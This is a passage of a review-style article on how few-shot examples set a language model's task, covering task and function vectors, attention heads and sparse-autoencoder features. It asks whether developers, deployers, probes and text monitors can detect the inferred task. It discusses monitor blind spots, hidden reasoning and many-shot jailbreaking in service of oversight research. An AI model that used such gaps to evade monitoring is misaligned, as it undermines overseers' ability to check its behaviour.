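# How Few-Shot Examples Set a Language Model's Task, and Whether Overseers Can Tell

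## In-context learning and what an overseer sees

In-context learning is the ability of a language model to pick up a task from its prompt, with no change to its weights, the numbers that training sets and that stay fixed from one prompt to the next. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, give a small case. The prompt is

> Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →

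and the model continues with "Yellow". Nobody asked for colours. Two worked input-output pairs (demonstrations, or shots) were enough. People rely on this all the time, because giving a couple of examples is often easier than describing what one wants. For anyone supervising the model there is a catch, which is that the word "colour" appears neither in the prompt nor in the answer.

### From prompt to answer

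A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its basic training task, as Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, describe it, is to predict the next token of a text. The model turns each token of the prompt into a vector (a long list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In every layer, attention heads bring in information from earlier positions in the text, and a small feed-forward network, the MLP, transforms what has arrived. Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, write this as a running sum:

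$$h_i^{l} = h_i^{l-1} + \sum_{k=1}^{K} a_{i,k}^{l} + m_i^{l}$$

Here $h_i^l$ is the vector for token $i$ after layer $l$, $a_{i,k}^l$ is the output of the $k$-th attention head, and $m_i^l$ is the output of the MLP. Such vectors are called the model's activations. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the next token is chosen using those scores.

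In the fruit prompt, the final position holds the arrow after "Corn". The arrow itself has nothing to do with colour, so whatever the model has extracted from the apple and the lime must reach that position through the attention heads, which add numbers to the arrow's vector. This makes the position a natural place to look for the task. Hendel and colleagues found a "task vector" there, an activation that makes the model do the task when they insert it into a prompt without demonstrations.

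Training changes a model's weights, which affects every later prompt, while a prompt changes only the activations, which are gone once the run is over. But *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) shows that running a transformer block with some context is mathematically equivalent to running it without the context and with a small adjustment to the MLP weights. So a handful of examples can act like a very brief retraining that leaves no altered weights to inspect afterwards.

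### Three tasks that can disagree

The written instruction is the part of the prompt that states what the model should do. It is distinct from the task a human reader would infer from the examples, and from the task the model has inferred, which is the rule or role it acts on after processing the whole prompt, whether or not any text states it. In the fruit example there is no written instruction, and the reader and the model infer the same task, but they may not always do so.

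Tamkin, Handa and colleagues (2022), in *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models*, gave people and models identical prompts. Each sentence had two features that could explain its label. For instance, "Paul Atreides may not be in the film studio" contains both a proper noun and a negation. Participants saw two labelled sentences, one per class, under an instruction with the crucial category blanked out, and then had to label a third. The prompt didn't show which feature determined the label, so accuracy should have been around 50%, and it mostly was. But when negation was the intended feature, people scored 100%. Negation was apparently more noticeable to people than to the models.

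When the researchers supplied up to twenty examples instead of an instruction, the best model, OpenAI's text-davinci-002, identified the intended feature more reliably than the human participants did. The participants were online contractors, a different one for each prompt, so the result doesn't show that the model would outperform careful experts. Whether people or the model do better, an overseer who reads the examples and finds the task obvious has learned something about how people interpret them, and only indirectly something about how the model does.

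A model infers a task *silently* when the prompt doesn't state the task and the output doesn't name it, as with the answer "Yellow". The model may still represent the task's name internally. *Unveiling In-Context Learning* (2024) tests whether the label "Red" triggers the unstated word "color" inside the model, using almost the same prompt, with apple and red followed by banana. Such a trace is not guaranteed, since a similar test in the paper on film reviews did not bring up the word "sentiment" very conspicuously.

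### Four examples, two rules

Suppose the prompt contains these four demonstrations and no instruction:

- "A warm, funny film with a perfect ending." → 1
- "The best thriller I have seen in years." → 1
- "Cold soup and a rude waiter." → 0
- "The pasta was overpriced and bland." → 0

All four lines fit a rule in which 1 means praise and 0 means complaint, but they also fit one in which 1 means films and 0 means restaurants. Both rules give 1 for the query "A moving film, beautifully acted", so a correct answer doesn't show which rule the model inferred. The same is true for any number of positive film reviews and negative restaurant reviews. An overseer needs a query on which the rules disagree, such as "The ramen was superb", which is 1 under the praise rule and 0 under the film rule. Without such a query, two models that inferred different tasks can produce identical logs.

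The example follows the design in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (Si, Friedman and colleagues, 2023). The two rules, $h_1$ and $h_2$, give the same answer on every demonstration and different answers on every test item. A model's $h_1$-accuracy is the share of test items on which it answers as $h_1$ would. Its $h_1$-accuracy and $h_2$-accuracy add up to 1, so a score of 0.5 means no preference. With sixteen demonstrations per prompt and 1,200 test items, two versions of GPT-3 strongly preferred sentiment to rival features such as topic, length or final punctuation. On question answering and on judging whether one sentence follows from another, the plain version tended to use shallow cues such as word overlap, while text-davinci-002, which had further training on instructions, used meaning. On toxic comments, neither version had a clear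 preference.

Si and colleagues tested whether a written instruction would resolve the ambiguity by naming the intended feature at the top of the prompt. When they asked text-davinci-002 for the less obvious feature, its average accuracy on that feature rose from 30.5% to about 55%, a large gain but still not far from chance. The plain version got slightly worse. Replacing some of the ambiguous examples with ones that fit only the intended rule brought text-davinci-002 to about 52%. Both models are years out of date, so the percentages are a poor guide to current ones. The method still applies to current models, and so does the underlying problem, because more examples of the same kind cannot remove it. *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (2026) makes this point about computer programs, noting that any finite set of examples fits infinitely many programs that diverge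 on unseen data.

So something other than the examples must decide between the tasks that fit them, and the obvious candidate is what the model learned in training. Lepori, Johnston and colleagues (2026), in *An Algorithmic Account of Few-Shot Concept Induction in Language Models*, found support for this in five small open models. They showed each model lists of four words from one category, such as birds or sports, and measured how the earlier words shifted the activations for the last one. A single fixed linear map, applied to the average of the four words' initial vectors, predicted the shift about as well as a more flexible non-linear model. They interpret the map as stored knowledge about which features usually matter when things are grouped, so that being a bird matters more than having a vowel as the second letter. The categories were familiar, and it is less clear what happens with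 odd, made-up groupings.

Newer models still differ on cases like these. In *From Copying to Composition*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) built prompts that define endings meaning "small", "big", "one" and "many" for made-up words. Each prompt shows three of the four combinations and asks for the fourth. For example, if the prompt gives *zud-or-um* for "big one" and asks for the "big many" form of *wug*, the correct answer is *wug-or-nak*, but a model that copies the endings of the nearest example will produce *wug-or-um*. Of 17 models, six strongly favoured the copied answer, eight strongly favoured the correct one, and three fell in between. Size did not explain the difference, since the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model copied while the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B combined the endings correctly.

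### Recognising a task and learning one

There are two rather different ways in which a model can get from demonstrations to a task. It may recognise a task that it already knows from training, or it may learn a new mapping from the pairs themselves. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, separated the two by tampering with the labels. Recognition, as they define it, ignores how inputs and labels pair up:

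$$p_\theta(y \mid x_{\text{test}}, \{x_i, y_i\}) = p_\theta(y \mid x_{\text{test}}, \{x_i\}, \{y_i\})$$

A model that sees film reviews labeled "positive" or "negative" can guess that the task is sentiment classification without checking which label goes with which review. To separate this kind of recognition from learning the mapping between inputs and labels, Pan and colleagues tested three families of models on 16 classification datasets under three conditions. GOLD used correct labels. RANDOM used labels drawn by chance, so the model could rely only on recognition. ABSTRACT replaced the labels with arbitrary numbers, letters or symbols and removed hints from the prompt, so the model had to learn the mapping.

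Accuracy under RANDOM stayed roughly flat across model sizes and numbers of examples. Even the smallest GPT-3 model, given eight examples with random labels, beat chance by around 10 points. Under ABSTRACT, small models did badly, while large ones improved steadily with more examples. With 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well with the new labels as with correct ordinary ones. The effect was weaker on harder tasks such as judging whether one sentence follows from another.

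Later work has found the same division inside the model. Yang, Cho and Inoue traced recognition and learning to largely different attention heads. The recognition heads push the activations toward the set of possible labels, and the learning heads turn them toward the correct one. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, found that the two abilities compete during pretraining, and that stronger competition goes with worse in-context learning. Pan and colleagues concede, however, that what looks like learning might be a more advanced kind of recognition, in which the model maps new patterns onto concepts it has already learned.

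Whether a model recognises a task or learns a new mapping affects what an overseer can infer from the demonstrations. If the model recognises the task, it saw that task in training, so the task probably has a name and evaluators may already have tested the model on it. But the examples can mislead. An overseer who reads film reviews with scrambled labels would conclude that there is no rule, or a perverse one, while the model still classifies the reviews by sentiment. If the model learns a mapping, the exact pairs matter, the rule may be unnamed and untested, and the model follows it more closely with each further example. Long prompts give a model the most opportunity to learn, which is one reason to ask which process is at work in many-shot jailbreaking, where an attacker fills a long prompt with examples of compliance until the model stops refusing.

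### Who can see what

"Overseer" covers several roles with very unequal access. Developers train the model and run it on their own machines. Deployers build products on it, usually through the developer's API. Both may use automated monitors, which are programs that screen traffic because no human could read it all.

A developer can in principle examine the prompt, the output, the activations and the reasoning text (the working that many models write before they answer). In practice, Google DeepMind does use activations. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes monitors that check Gemini's prompts for requests to help with cyberattacks. Some are language models that take the text of the prompt as input. Others are probes, small classifiers that take the activations from a middle layer. Probes need very little extra compute because Gemini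 has to compute the activations anyway. Both kinds of monitor classify only whether the request is an attack and don't describe the task that Gemini has inferred.

Deployers see much less. According to Anthropic's documentation page *Thinking*, customers never receive Claude's raw reasoning. They can get a summary written by a different model, but on the newer models it is off by default. OpenAI also hides the raw reasoning and provides a summary only on request, according to its *Reasoning models* guide. Google likewise offers summaries of Gemini's "raw thoughts". A deployer that runs an open-weight model on its own hardware can see much more. The programmer Armin Ronacher points out that in gpt-oss, OpenAI's open model, the reasoning is ordinary text between markers, and whoever runs the model can also read its activations.

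| Overseer | Prompt | Output | Reasoning text | Activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Deployer using an API | yes | yes | summary at most | no |
| Deployer running an open-weight model | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Monitor that reads text | if supplied | if supplied | if supplied | no |
| Probe | no | no | no | yes |

A model's reasoning text can reveal an inferred task that doesn't show in its output, but overseers may not always have that text to read. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) calls this opportunity fragile because changes in training or model design could eliminate readable reasoning. The model may also not write any reasoning for a given request. Anthropic notes that Claude can skip its reasoning on simple requests, and completing a short list of pairs is a very simple request.

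An API deployer may therefore see only four reviews and a column of ones and zeros, all of them correct. The developer also has the activations, but these are numbers with no label identifying the task. Can any of these overseers find out which task a model has inferred before it receives a query on which the possible tasks give different answers? They could try asking the model, reading its activations or checking the inferred task against the written instruction.

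## How examples become a task representation inside the model

Researchers can use a technique called patching to test what the examples have contributed at the final arrow of the fruit prompt. They copy the activation there and use it to replace the matching activation in a run on another prompt, one that contains no examples. If the copied activation carries the task of naming colours, the model should name colours in the second run.

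### Separating the learning from the answering

Hendel and colleagues write $S$ for the demonstrations, $x$ for the query and $T$ for the model, so that $T([S,x])$ is an ordinary few-shot answer. Their hypothesis is that this single computation splits into two:

$$T([S,x]) = f(x;\, \mathcal{A}(S))$$

The first part, $\mathcal{A}$, turns the demonstrations into a vector $\theta$, the task vector, independently of the query. The second part, $f$, applies the rule in $\theta$ to the query without using the demonstrations again. The architecture doesn't guarantee this split, because every layer at the arrow can use both the demonstrations and the query. A model could instead compare "Corn" with each earlier fruit and base its answer on the most similar one, in which case no vector would represent the task.

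To test the hypothesis, they pick a layer $L$ and treat everything up to it as $\mathcal{A}$ and everything after it as $f$. The procedure keeps information about corn out of the arrow's activation at layer $L$ and prevents the later layers from using the demonstrations, since either could invalidate the test.

1. Run the model on the demonstrations followed by a dummy query, such as "Plum →", and copy the activation at the last arrow after layer $L$. This is $\theta$, and it cannot contain anything about corn.
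2. Run the model again on "Corn →" alone, so that there are no demonstrations to consult.
3. At layer $L$ of the second run, overwrite the arrow's activation with $\theta$ and let the remaining layers finish.

If the model now produces "Yellow", the task must have travelled in $\theta$, since nothing else passed from the first run to the second.

Hendel and colleagues tried this on 18 tasks with one-token answers, covering letter and list manipulation, translation, grammar, and facts such as capital cities. They used seven open models with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters: three sizes of LLaMA, three of Pythia, and GPT-J. They chose $L$ by trying different layers on a separate set of queries, and the best layer was at a similar intermediate depth in every model. With the vector, the models kept around 80–90% of their normal few-shot accuracy. With neither the vector nor examples, they reached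 only 10–20%.

Accuracy varied widely around these averages. LLaMA 13B put verbs into the past tense 1% of the time with no examples, 98% with demonstrations and 100% with the vector. On French-to-English translation, accuracy was 54% with the vector and 72% with demonstrations, and on lower-casing a letter, GPT-J scored 46% with the vector and 100% with demonstrations. A few cases are weak tests of the vector because the model already does well without examples. LLaMA 30B, for instance, picks the first item of a list 96% of the time without any.

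If the vector represents the task and not the particular examples, it should also change little when the examples change. To test this in LLaMA 7B, the researchers made 50 vectors per task, each from different examples and a different dummy query. Vectors for the same task were closer to one another than to vectors for other tasks.

### A prompt for one task and a vector for another

These results show that a vector can replace missing demonstrations. In normal use, however, the demonstrations are present, and the later layers might use them directly. To test this, Hendel and colleagues took pairs of tasks with the same kind of input, filled the prompt with demonstrations of task A, and patched in the vector for task B.

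| Task A, shown in the prompt | Task B, in the inserted vector | Accuracy on A, nothing inserted | Accuracy on B, vector inserted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next letter | To uppercase | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| Last item of a list | First item of a list | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| Present to past tense | Present tense to "-ing" form | 0.96 | 0.95 |

Given a prompt of letters followed by their successors, the model capitalised the query about three-quarters of the time. Hendel and colleagues conclude that the later layers rely mainly on $\theta$ and largely disregard the demonstrations. But the evidence is limited to three pairs of very simple tasks, and the published figures don't show whether the remaining answers followed the demonstrations or were just wrong. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) describes a similar swap in a small transformer trained from scratch to predict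 the next state in a sequence. There too, the results are consistent with the model combining the task information in the inserted vector with the current state of the original sequence.

The conflict test matters to anyone who oversees a model by reading its prompts, because the two runs in each row have identical text and a reader would expect task A both times. In normal use nobody inserts vectors, so the prompt and the weights together determine the activation. But a human reader can't carry out that computation and has to guess what $\mathcal{A}$ computes from the examples. The guess is easy for "a → b". For the film and restaurant reviews in the last section, the result could be either the praise rule or the film rule, and the text doesn't show which.

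The task information that the reader lacks is in a vector at the last position, somewhere in the middle layers, before the model has written any of its answer. Turning that vector into words is a separate problem, since patching works whether or not anyone understands what is being moved.

### Finding the heads that carry the task

The activation at the arrow contains more than the task. Todd, Li and colleagues, working at the same time as Hendel's group, looked for the attention heads that carry information about the task there (*Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, 2023).

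Researchers first tried a crude way to make GPT-J give antonyms without examples. They averaged the last token's activation over many antonym prompts and added that average at layer 12 while the model processed a word with no examples. GPT-J then gave the antonym 24.3% of the time. To isolate the task representation more cleanly, they used causal mediation analysis, disrupting the behaviour and measuring which single attention head did most to restore it.

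Write $a_{\ell j}$ for the output of head $j$ in layer $\ell$ at the final position. The first step is to average it over the set $P_t$ of normal prompts for a task $t$:

$$\bar{a}_{\ell j}^{\,t} = \frac{1}{|P_t|}\sum_{p \in P_t} a_{\ell j}(p)$$

Next comes the damage. In a corrupted prompt $\tilde{p}$, the labels are shuffled among the inputs, so that "hot" might be paired with "short", and the probability of the correct answer $y$ drops. The researchers then rerun the corrupted prompt with one change: they replace the output of a single head with its average from the normal prompts. The head's causal indirect effect is the probability it wins back:

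$$\mathrm{CIE}(a_{\ell j} \mid \tilde{p}) = M(\tilde{p} \mid a_{\ell j} := \bar{a}_{\ell j}^{\,t})[y] - M(\tilde{p})[y]$$

Here $M(\cdot)[y]$ is the probability that the model gives to $y$. If restoring one head lifts that probability from 0.10 to 0.25, say, the head scores 0.15, and a head that has nothing to do with the task should score about zero. Averaging the scores over prompts and tasks gives a ranking. The function vector is the sum of the mean outputs of the top-ranked heads, $H$:

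$$v_t = \sum_{a_{\ell j} \in H} \bar{a}_{\ell j}^{\,t}$$

$H$ contains 10 of GPT-J's 448 heads and 100 of Llama 2 70B's 5,120. Within each model, $H$ is the same for every task, and only the heads' outputs differ. At the final position, these heads attend mostly to the output words of the demonstrations.

Adding the function vector about a third of the way up the network raised GPT-J's accuracy on six tasks from 39% to 91% for prompts with shuffled labels, and from 5.5% to 57.5% for prompts with no examples. Llama 2 70B's accuracy rose from 52% to 96.5% and from 8% to 84% in the same two conditions. Todd and colleagues counted only queries that the model answered correctly after ten normal demonstrations, so these figures measure how much of an existing ability the vector restores. The fairly high initial accuracy with shuffled labels is expected, because models can often recognise a task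 from mismatched pairs.

The vectors also work in ordinary prose. Adding the antonym vector raised the rate at which GPT-J continued sentences of the form "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means" with the antonym of x from 0.3% to 67.7%. With the English-to-French vector, it continued 'The word "daily" means' with "tous les jours". In another case the model also translated the rest of the sentence, although the demonstrations had shown only single words. Todd and colleagues take this as a sign that the vector had captured more than the original task. This is a slight concern for overseers because it suggests that an inferred task can be broader than its examples.

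Some vectors can be combined, though not reliably, to produce a task that no prompt demonstrated. Adding the vector for "copy the last item of the list" to the one for "give the capital of the first country", then subtracting the one for "copy the first item", made GPT-J give the capital of the *last* country 60% of the time, compared with 32% after ten real demonstrations of that task. The same method reached only 7% for the antonym of the last word.

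### Task heads and copying heads

An older explanation of in-context learning relies on induction heads. When the current token has appeared earlier in the text, an induction head attends to the token that followed it last time and makes that token more likely to come next. If "Marie Curie" appeared earlier, for example, a second "Marie" makes "Curie" more likely. If few-shot learning were mostly this kind of copying, there might be no task representation, and people reading the prompt could see anything the model copied.

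Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 models, from a 70-million-parameter Pythia to Llama 2 7B. They scored heads for induction on random token sequences repeated once, ranked function-vector heads with Todd's method, and took the top 2% on each measure. The two groups had no heads in common in seven models and overlapped by 5–15% in the rest. The scores were still correlated. A typical function-vector head scored higher on induction than about 90–95% of all heads in its model, and a typical induction head ranked similarly high on the function-vector measure.

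The correlation complicates the obvious experiment of disabling each group and measuring the effect. Disabling induction heads (replacing their outputs with an average) reduces few-shot accuracy, as earlier researchers found, but some of those heads also act as function-vector heads. When Yin and Steinhardt spared the top function-vector heads, removing induction heads from models with over a billion parameters reduced accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still caused a large drop. The difference between the two effects grew with model size, and in the smallest model the two kinds of head mattered about equally.

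Yin and Steinhardt argue that earlier work favoured induction heads mostly because it measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Induction heads do matter more than function-vector heads on that measure in all but the smallest models, but it isn't a good measure of learning a task from examples. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) likewise found function-vector heads causally important for tasks that copying cannot solve.

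One mechanism may develop from the other during training. In published training snapshots of the Pythia models, induction heads appear at around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads start out as induction heads, and none were seen to change in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt favor the explanation that learning to copy helps the model develop the more abstract mechanism. They also consider that these heads might perform several functions at once, but find this hard to reconcile with the damage caused by removing function-vector heads that do little induction.

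Adding up the effects of the top heads can hide opposing effects among them. Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, gave three small Pythia models pairs of numbers labelled A or B by an unstated rule, for example A whenever the sum exceeds 7. Among the heads that responded to the labels, some pushed towards the correct answer and others consistently pushed against it. Removing the second group raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points in all six combinations of model and task. In the 410-million-parameter model on one of the tasks, the two groups cancelled almost exactly, so removing both hardly changed the average support for the correct answer. These models were barely above chance (54.6% in that case, on a two-way choice), so stronger models may well behave differently. Even so, the result suggests that a small total effect is not good evidence that a group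 of heads is irrelevant to the task.

### Detecting a task and executing it

In *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*, Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2025) used sparse autoencoders to examine task vectors, which make the model perform the demonstrated task. Sparse autoencoders are auxiliary networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. These directions, called features, often have a recognisable meaning. When the researchers applied the autoencoders directly to task vectors, they got mostly irrelevant features, so they added an optimisation step that discards as many features as possible while keeping the vector's effect on the task.

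In Gemma 1 2B, two families of features emerged:

- *Task-execution features* are active just before the model carries out a task. In the phrase "hot and cold", the antonym feature activates on "and". In few-shot prompts, about 90% of the activation of these features falls on the arrows.
- *Task-detection features* are active when the text has just completed an instance of the task. About 97% of their activation falls on the output words of the demonstrations.

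The detection features work best at layer 11, one layer before the execution features do. To test whether the detection features drive the execution features, the researchers removed the detection features. The execution features then weakened substantially for most tasks, but the link was unusually weak for naming a person's profession and for turning verbs into their "-ing" form.

The optimisation step selects features that help with the task, so it is not very surprising that the surviving features do. The sharp division by position and the effect of removing features are better evidence, because the selection didn't guarantee either result. The map is still incomplete. Kharlapenko and colleagues searched only layers 10 to 17 of the model's 18, and a circuit of 500 parts recovered about 60% of the full model's performance.

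If each completed pair activates detection features, the model has to combine the evidence from all the pairs. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this step in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, mainly in Gemma 2 2B. They extracted a function vector for each demonstration by restricting the final position's attention to that demonstration and the query. A weighted sum of these vectors came very close to the vector for the full prompt, with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925 (1 means the same direction).

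The weights depend on how informative each example is. A pair such as "put → put" fits both "past tense" and "copy the word", while "go → went" fits only the first. In prompts where two thirds of the examples were ambiguous, the function-vector heads gave extra attention to the unambiguous ones. This effect was stronger when the model could use earlier examples to process later ones. On one verb-tense task with ten examples, this raised the unambiguous examples' share of the attention given to examples from 32% to 61%.

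The four film and restaurant reviews give such a mechanism no basis for favouring one task over another. One positive restaurant review labelled 1 would do more to identify the task than all four of them, though Si's group found that even clarifying examples don't always determine which task the model performs.

### More examples make the representation tighter

Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *From Compression to Expansion*, measured how distinct the tasks are at each layer. For two tasks $t$ and $t'$, let $\mathrm{var}_t$ be the average squared distance of task $t$'s final-position activations from their mean $\bar{h}_t$. They then compute

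$$\frac{\mathrm{var}_t + \mathrm{var}_{t'}}{2\,\lVert \bar{h}_t - \bar{h}_{t'} \rVert^2}$$

and add this up over all pairs of tasks. A low value means that prompts for the same task give similar activations and prompts for different tasks give different ones. From the first layer to the last, the value falls and then rises again. The falling part is compression, in which the model boils the demonstrations down to the task, and the rising part is expansion, in which the query comes in and the activations spread out towards particular answers. The turning point is also the layer where patching works best, which helps explain why Hendel's best layers lay in the middle.

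The pattern appeared in Llama 3, Pythia, GPT-J and DeepSeek-Coder, and also in Mamba, which has no attention heads. An untrained network did not show the pattern, which developed during training. The tasks were simple operations on letters and lists.

As the number of demonstrations $K$ grows, the clusters tighten and move apart. With no demonstrations, two tasks that share a query have the same activation. Each added example moves the average activation towards a limit specific to the task. The remaining distance to that limit and the variance of individual prompts around the average both shrink roughly as $1/K$. By this estimate, going from 5 to 50 demonstrations removes about nine tenths of the remaining distance, while going from 50 to 55 changes very little.

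Jiang and colleagues prove that both quantities fall at this rate for a single simplified attention layer. Intuitively, this happens because attention takes a weighted average. With more demonstrations, the query gets a smaller share of the weight, and the peculiarities of individual examples cancel out.

Averaging also makes the representation robust to wrong examples. When up to 40% of the input-output pairs were wrong, accuracy was largely unaffected and the tasks remained distinguishable inside the model. Beyond that, both deteriorated quickly. Errors late in the prompt did more harm than early ones, because correct examples after an early error could partly compensate for it. An overseer who notices several wrong pairs in a prompt therefore can't assume that the model has failed to identify the task.

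### What holds in newer models

Much of this evidence comes from models that are now old or small. Hendel's and Todd's experiments used models from 2021 to 2023, and Yin and Steinhardt tested models with at most 7 billion parameters. Kharlapenko and colleagues traced the link from detection to execution only in Gemma 1 2B, though they also found task-execution features in models of other families and sizes. The largest model in any of these experiments is Llama 2 70B.

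In the broadest replication, *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind used Hendel's procedure to extract task vectors from Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion parameters, and repeated the main experiments on Qwen3 models with 4 to 14 billion. The vectors again restored the task in prompts without examples, and Todd's extraction method gave consistent results. On 12 of 14 simple tasks, vectors taken after more demonstrations worked better. The two exceptions were counting the colours and counting the fruits in a list of three. On these two tasks, the models improved with more examples, but even a vector taken after 32 examples recovered less than half of the few-shot accuracy.

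The tightening replicated less consistently. In Gemma 3, vectors from different prompts generally became more alike as demonstrations were added, much as Jiang's group had found, but in some Qwen3 models they became more varied. So vectors can apparently get better at inducing a task without becoming more alike.

How much one vector can carry is also limited. Xiong, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators*, found with Qwen3 and Llama 3 models that fixed vectors recover much of the benefit of examples on simple tasks but fail when the answer takes several steps of reasoning. In-context learning also doesn't always produce a clear task vector. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, trained small transformers from scratch on tasks such as linear regression and found that task vectors emerged only with certain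 prompt formats. Even then the vectors were often weak, and in deeper models the task information seemed to spread over several layers.

Li and colleagues also patched activations from other positions in the prompt, such as the "Q" and "A" that mark each turn and the line breaks between them. Most of these activations did not reliably transfer the task, but those from the colon just before the answer did. A simple classifier could identify the task from activations at nearly any position, but the vector that can make the model perform the task forms only at certain tokens, shortly before the model uses it. This affects where an overseer should look, because a probe that correctly identifies the task halfway through a prompt may be reading activations that have little effect on what the model does later.

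## Whether examples and instructions produce the same representation

Suppose an overseer writes "Map a country to its capital city" above a list of examples and wants to know whether the model inferred that task from the examples. The overseer could extract one vector from the instruction alone and another from the examples alone, then measure how close they are. This works only if the model represents a task in roughly the same way however the prompt presents it. Otherwise, the vectors can be far apart even when the task is the same.

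### Function vectors from instructions

In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) extended Todd's method to prompts that contain an instruction and no examples. Todd's group had made uninformative prompts by shuffling labels, but an instruction has no labels to shuffle, so Davidson's group replaced the instruction with a random string of tokens about as probable as the instruction, a passage of ordinary text of similar length and probability, or an instruction for a different task. They scored the heads as Todd's group had. Llama 3.1 405B wrote the instructions after seeing worked examples, and the researchers kept the five best for each task. They used about 50 of Todd's datasets and mainly Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, both base and instruction-tuned.

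Instructions also yield working function vectors. In the best models, adding one raised accuracy on bare queries from below 20% to above 50%. But these vectors came mostly from different heads than the vectors from examples. The top 20 heads for instructions and the top 20 for examples had seven in common in the 3B models and four in the 8B models. This is still well above chance, since two random sets of 20 from the 8B model's 1,024 heads would share fewer than one on average. The instruction heads also had lower causal scores, which suggests that inferring a task from an instruction involves more heads, each with a smaller effect.

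The researchers also built hybrid vectors that combined the heads from one kind of prompt with the activations from the other. Every hybrid did worse than the matching non-hybrid vector. Instruction heads with demonstration activations mostly lost less accuracy than the reverse combination. This suggests that instruction heads play a minor part in learning from examples, and that demonstration heads are less useful for instructions. Learning from examples may be the more basic ability. In the OLMo 2 family, demonstration vectors already worked in the base model, while instruction vectors improved markedly with supervised fine-tuning and again with preference training.

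Adding both vectors together usually worked better than adding either one alone. The exception was the base Llama 3.1 8B, where the vectors seem to have been inserted at a poor layer. Part of the gain comes from the intervention being stronger, since in a control experiment, adding the same vector twice did about as well for some models and tests. The small overlap between heads is therefore better evidence than this gain that the two vectors carry complementary information.

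An overseer who monitors one layer and one position can't conclude from a low similarity between the two vectors that the instruction and the examples disagree. The overseer would first have to measure how similar the vectors are when the instruction and examples are known to match. Davidson and colleagues expect that monitoring will be harder in realistic prompts because the representation depends on how the task is presented, and such prompts may combine instructions, several kinds of demonstration and role descriptions. They also say they can't rule out a common representation that their method missed.

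### One task in several formats

Changing the format of the examples can have a similar effect. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) studied seven relations, including antonyms, cause and effect, and plurals. They presented each relation through open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions involving another language, and multiple-choice questions. In Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, function vectors from open-ended prompts were nearly orthogonal to those from multiple-choice prompts for the same relation (a cosine similarity near zero). In Llama 3.1 70B, vectors from prompts with the same question type had an average similarity of 0.90. The vectors grouped by format more than by relation.

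The researchers then looked for heads that do track the relation. For each head, they compared its outputs on every pair of prompts to check whether prompts with the same relation gave more similar outputs, regardless of format. They summed the outputs of the best heads and called the result a *concept vector*. Concept vectors grouped by relation across formats, although they kept some trace of the format. The two kinds of vector came from almost entirely different heads. The top five heads for each had none in common in any model, and the top 20 had at most four.

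To see what each kind of vector does, the researchers gave Llama 3.1 70B prompts with three examples of antonyms and two of English-to-French translation. When the query was "salty", the model preferred the French translation, with a probability of 49% on its first token, against 2% for "sweet". They then added antonym vectors taken from prompts in the three formats:

| Source of the antonym vector | Largest effect of the function vector | Largest effect of the concept vector |
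|---|---|---|
| Open-ended, English | "sweet" +56 points | "sweet" +49 points |
| Open-ended, French | first token of a French antonym +31 points | "sweet" +54 points |
| Multiple choice | an opening bracket +53 points | "sweet" +35 points |

The multiple-choice function vector made the model start its answer in multiple-choice style, so the vector encoded the answer format as well as the antonym task. The concept vectors produced the same word each time. This example covers one query, with each vector applied at the layer where it worked best. Across the whole experiment, concept vectors generally had smaller effects, and they had almost none when the prompt contained no examples. Opiełka and colleagues conclude that concept vectors can strengthen a task that is already present but cannot start one. They leave open whether the concept-vector heads detect the task for the function-vector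 heads to execute or form a separate backup circuit.

A monitor that reads the function-vector heads could flag a harmless change from open-ended questions to multiple choice as a change of task. Reading the concept-vector heads would give a steadier signal, but that signal is less closely linked to what the model then does.

### Heads whose output names the task

*Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the main evidence for a shared representation. The researchers converted each attention head's output directly into scores for vocabulary words, and found heads whose top words describe the task. On antonym prompts, for example, some heads give "opposite" and "reverse". One head in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct gives "cities" for capital-city prompts, whether they contain an instruction or examples, and "companies" when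 the task is to name a product's maker.

On average across 17 simple tasks, 73% of these "lexical task heads" were the same for instructions and examples. To test whether the heads function the same way in both cases, the researchers patched their average outputs from each kind of prompt into bare queries such as "Japan:". Outputs from instructions and from examples raised accuracy by similar amounts, while outputs from a related task (naming the currency) did not.

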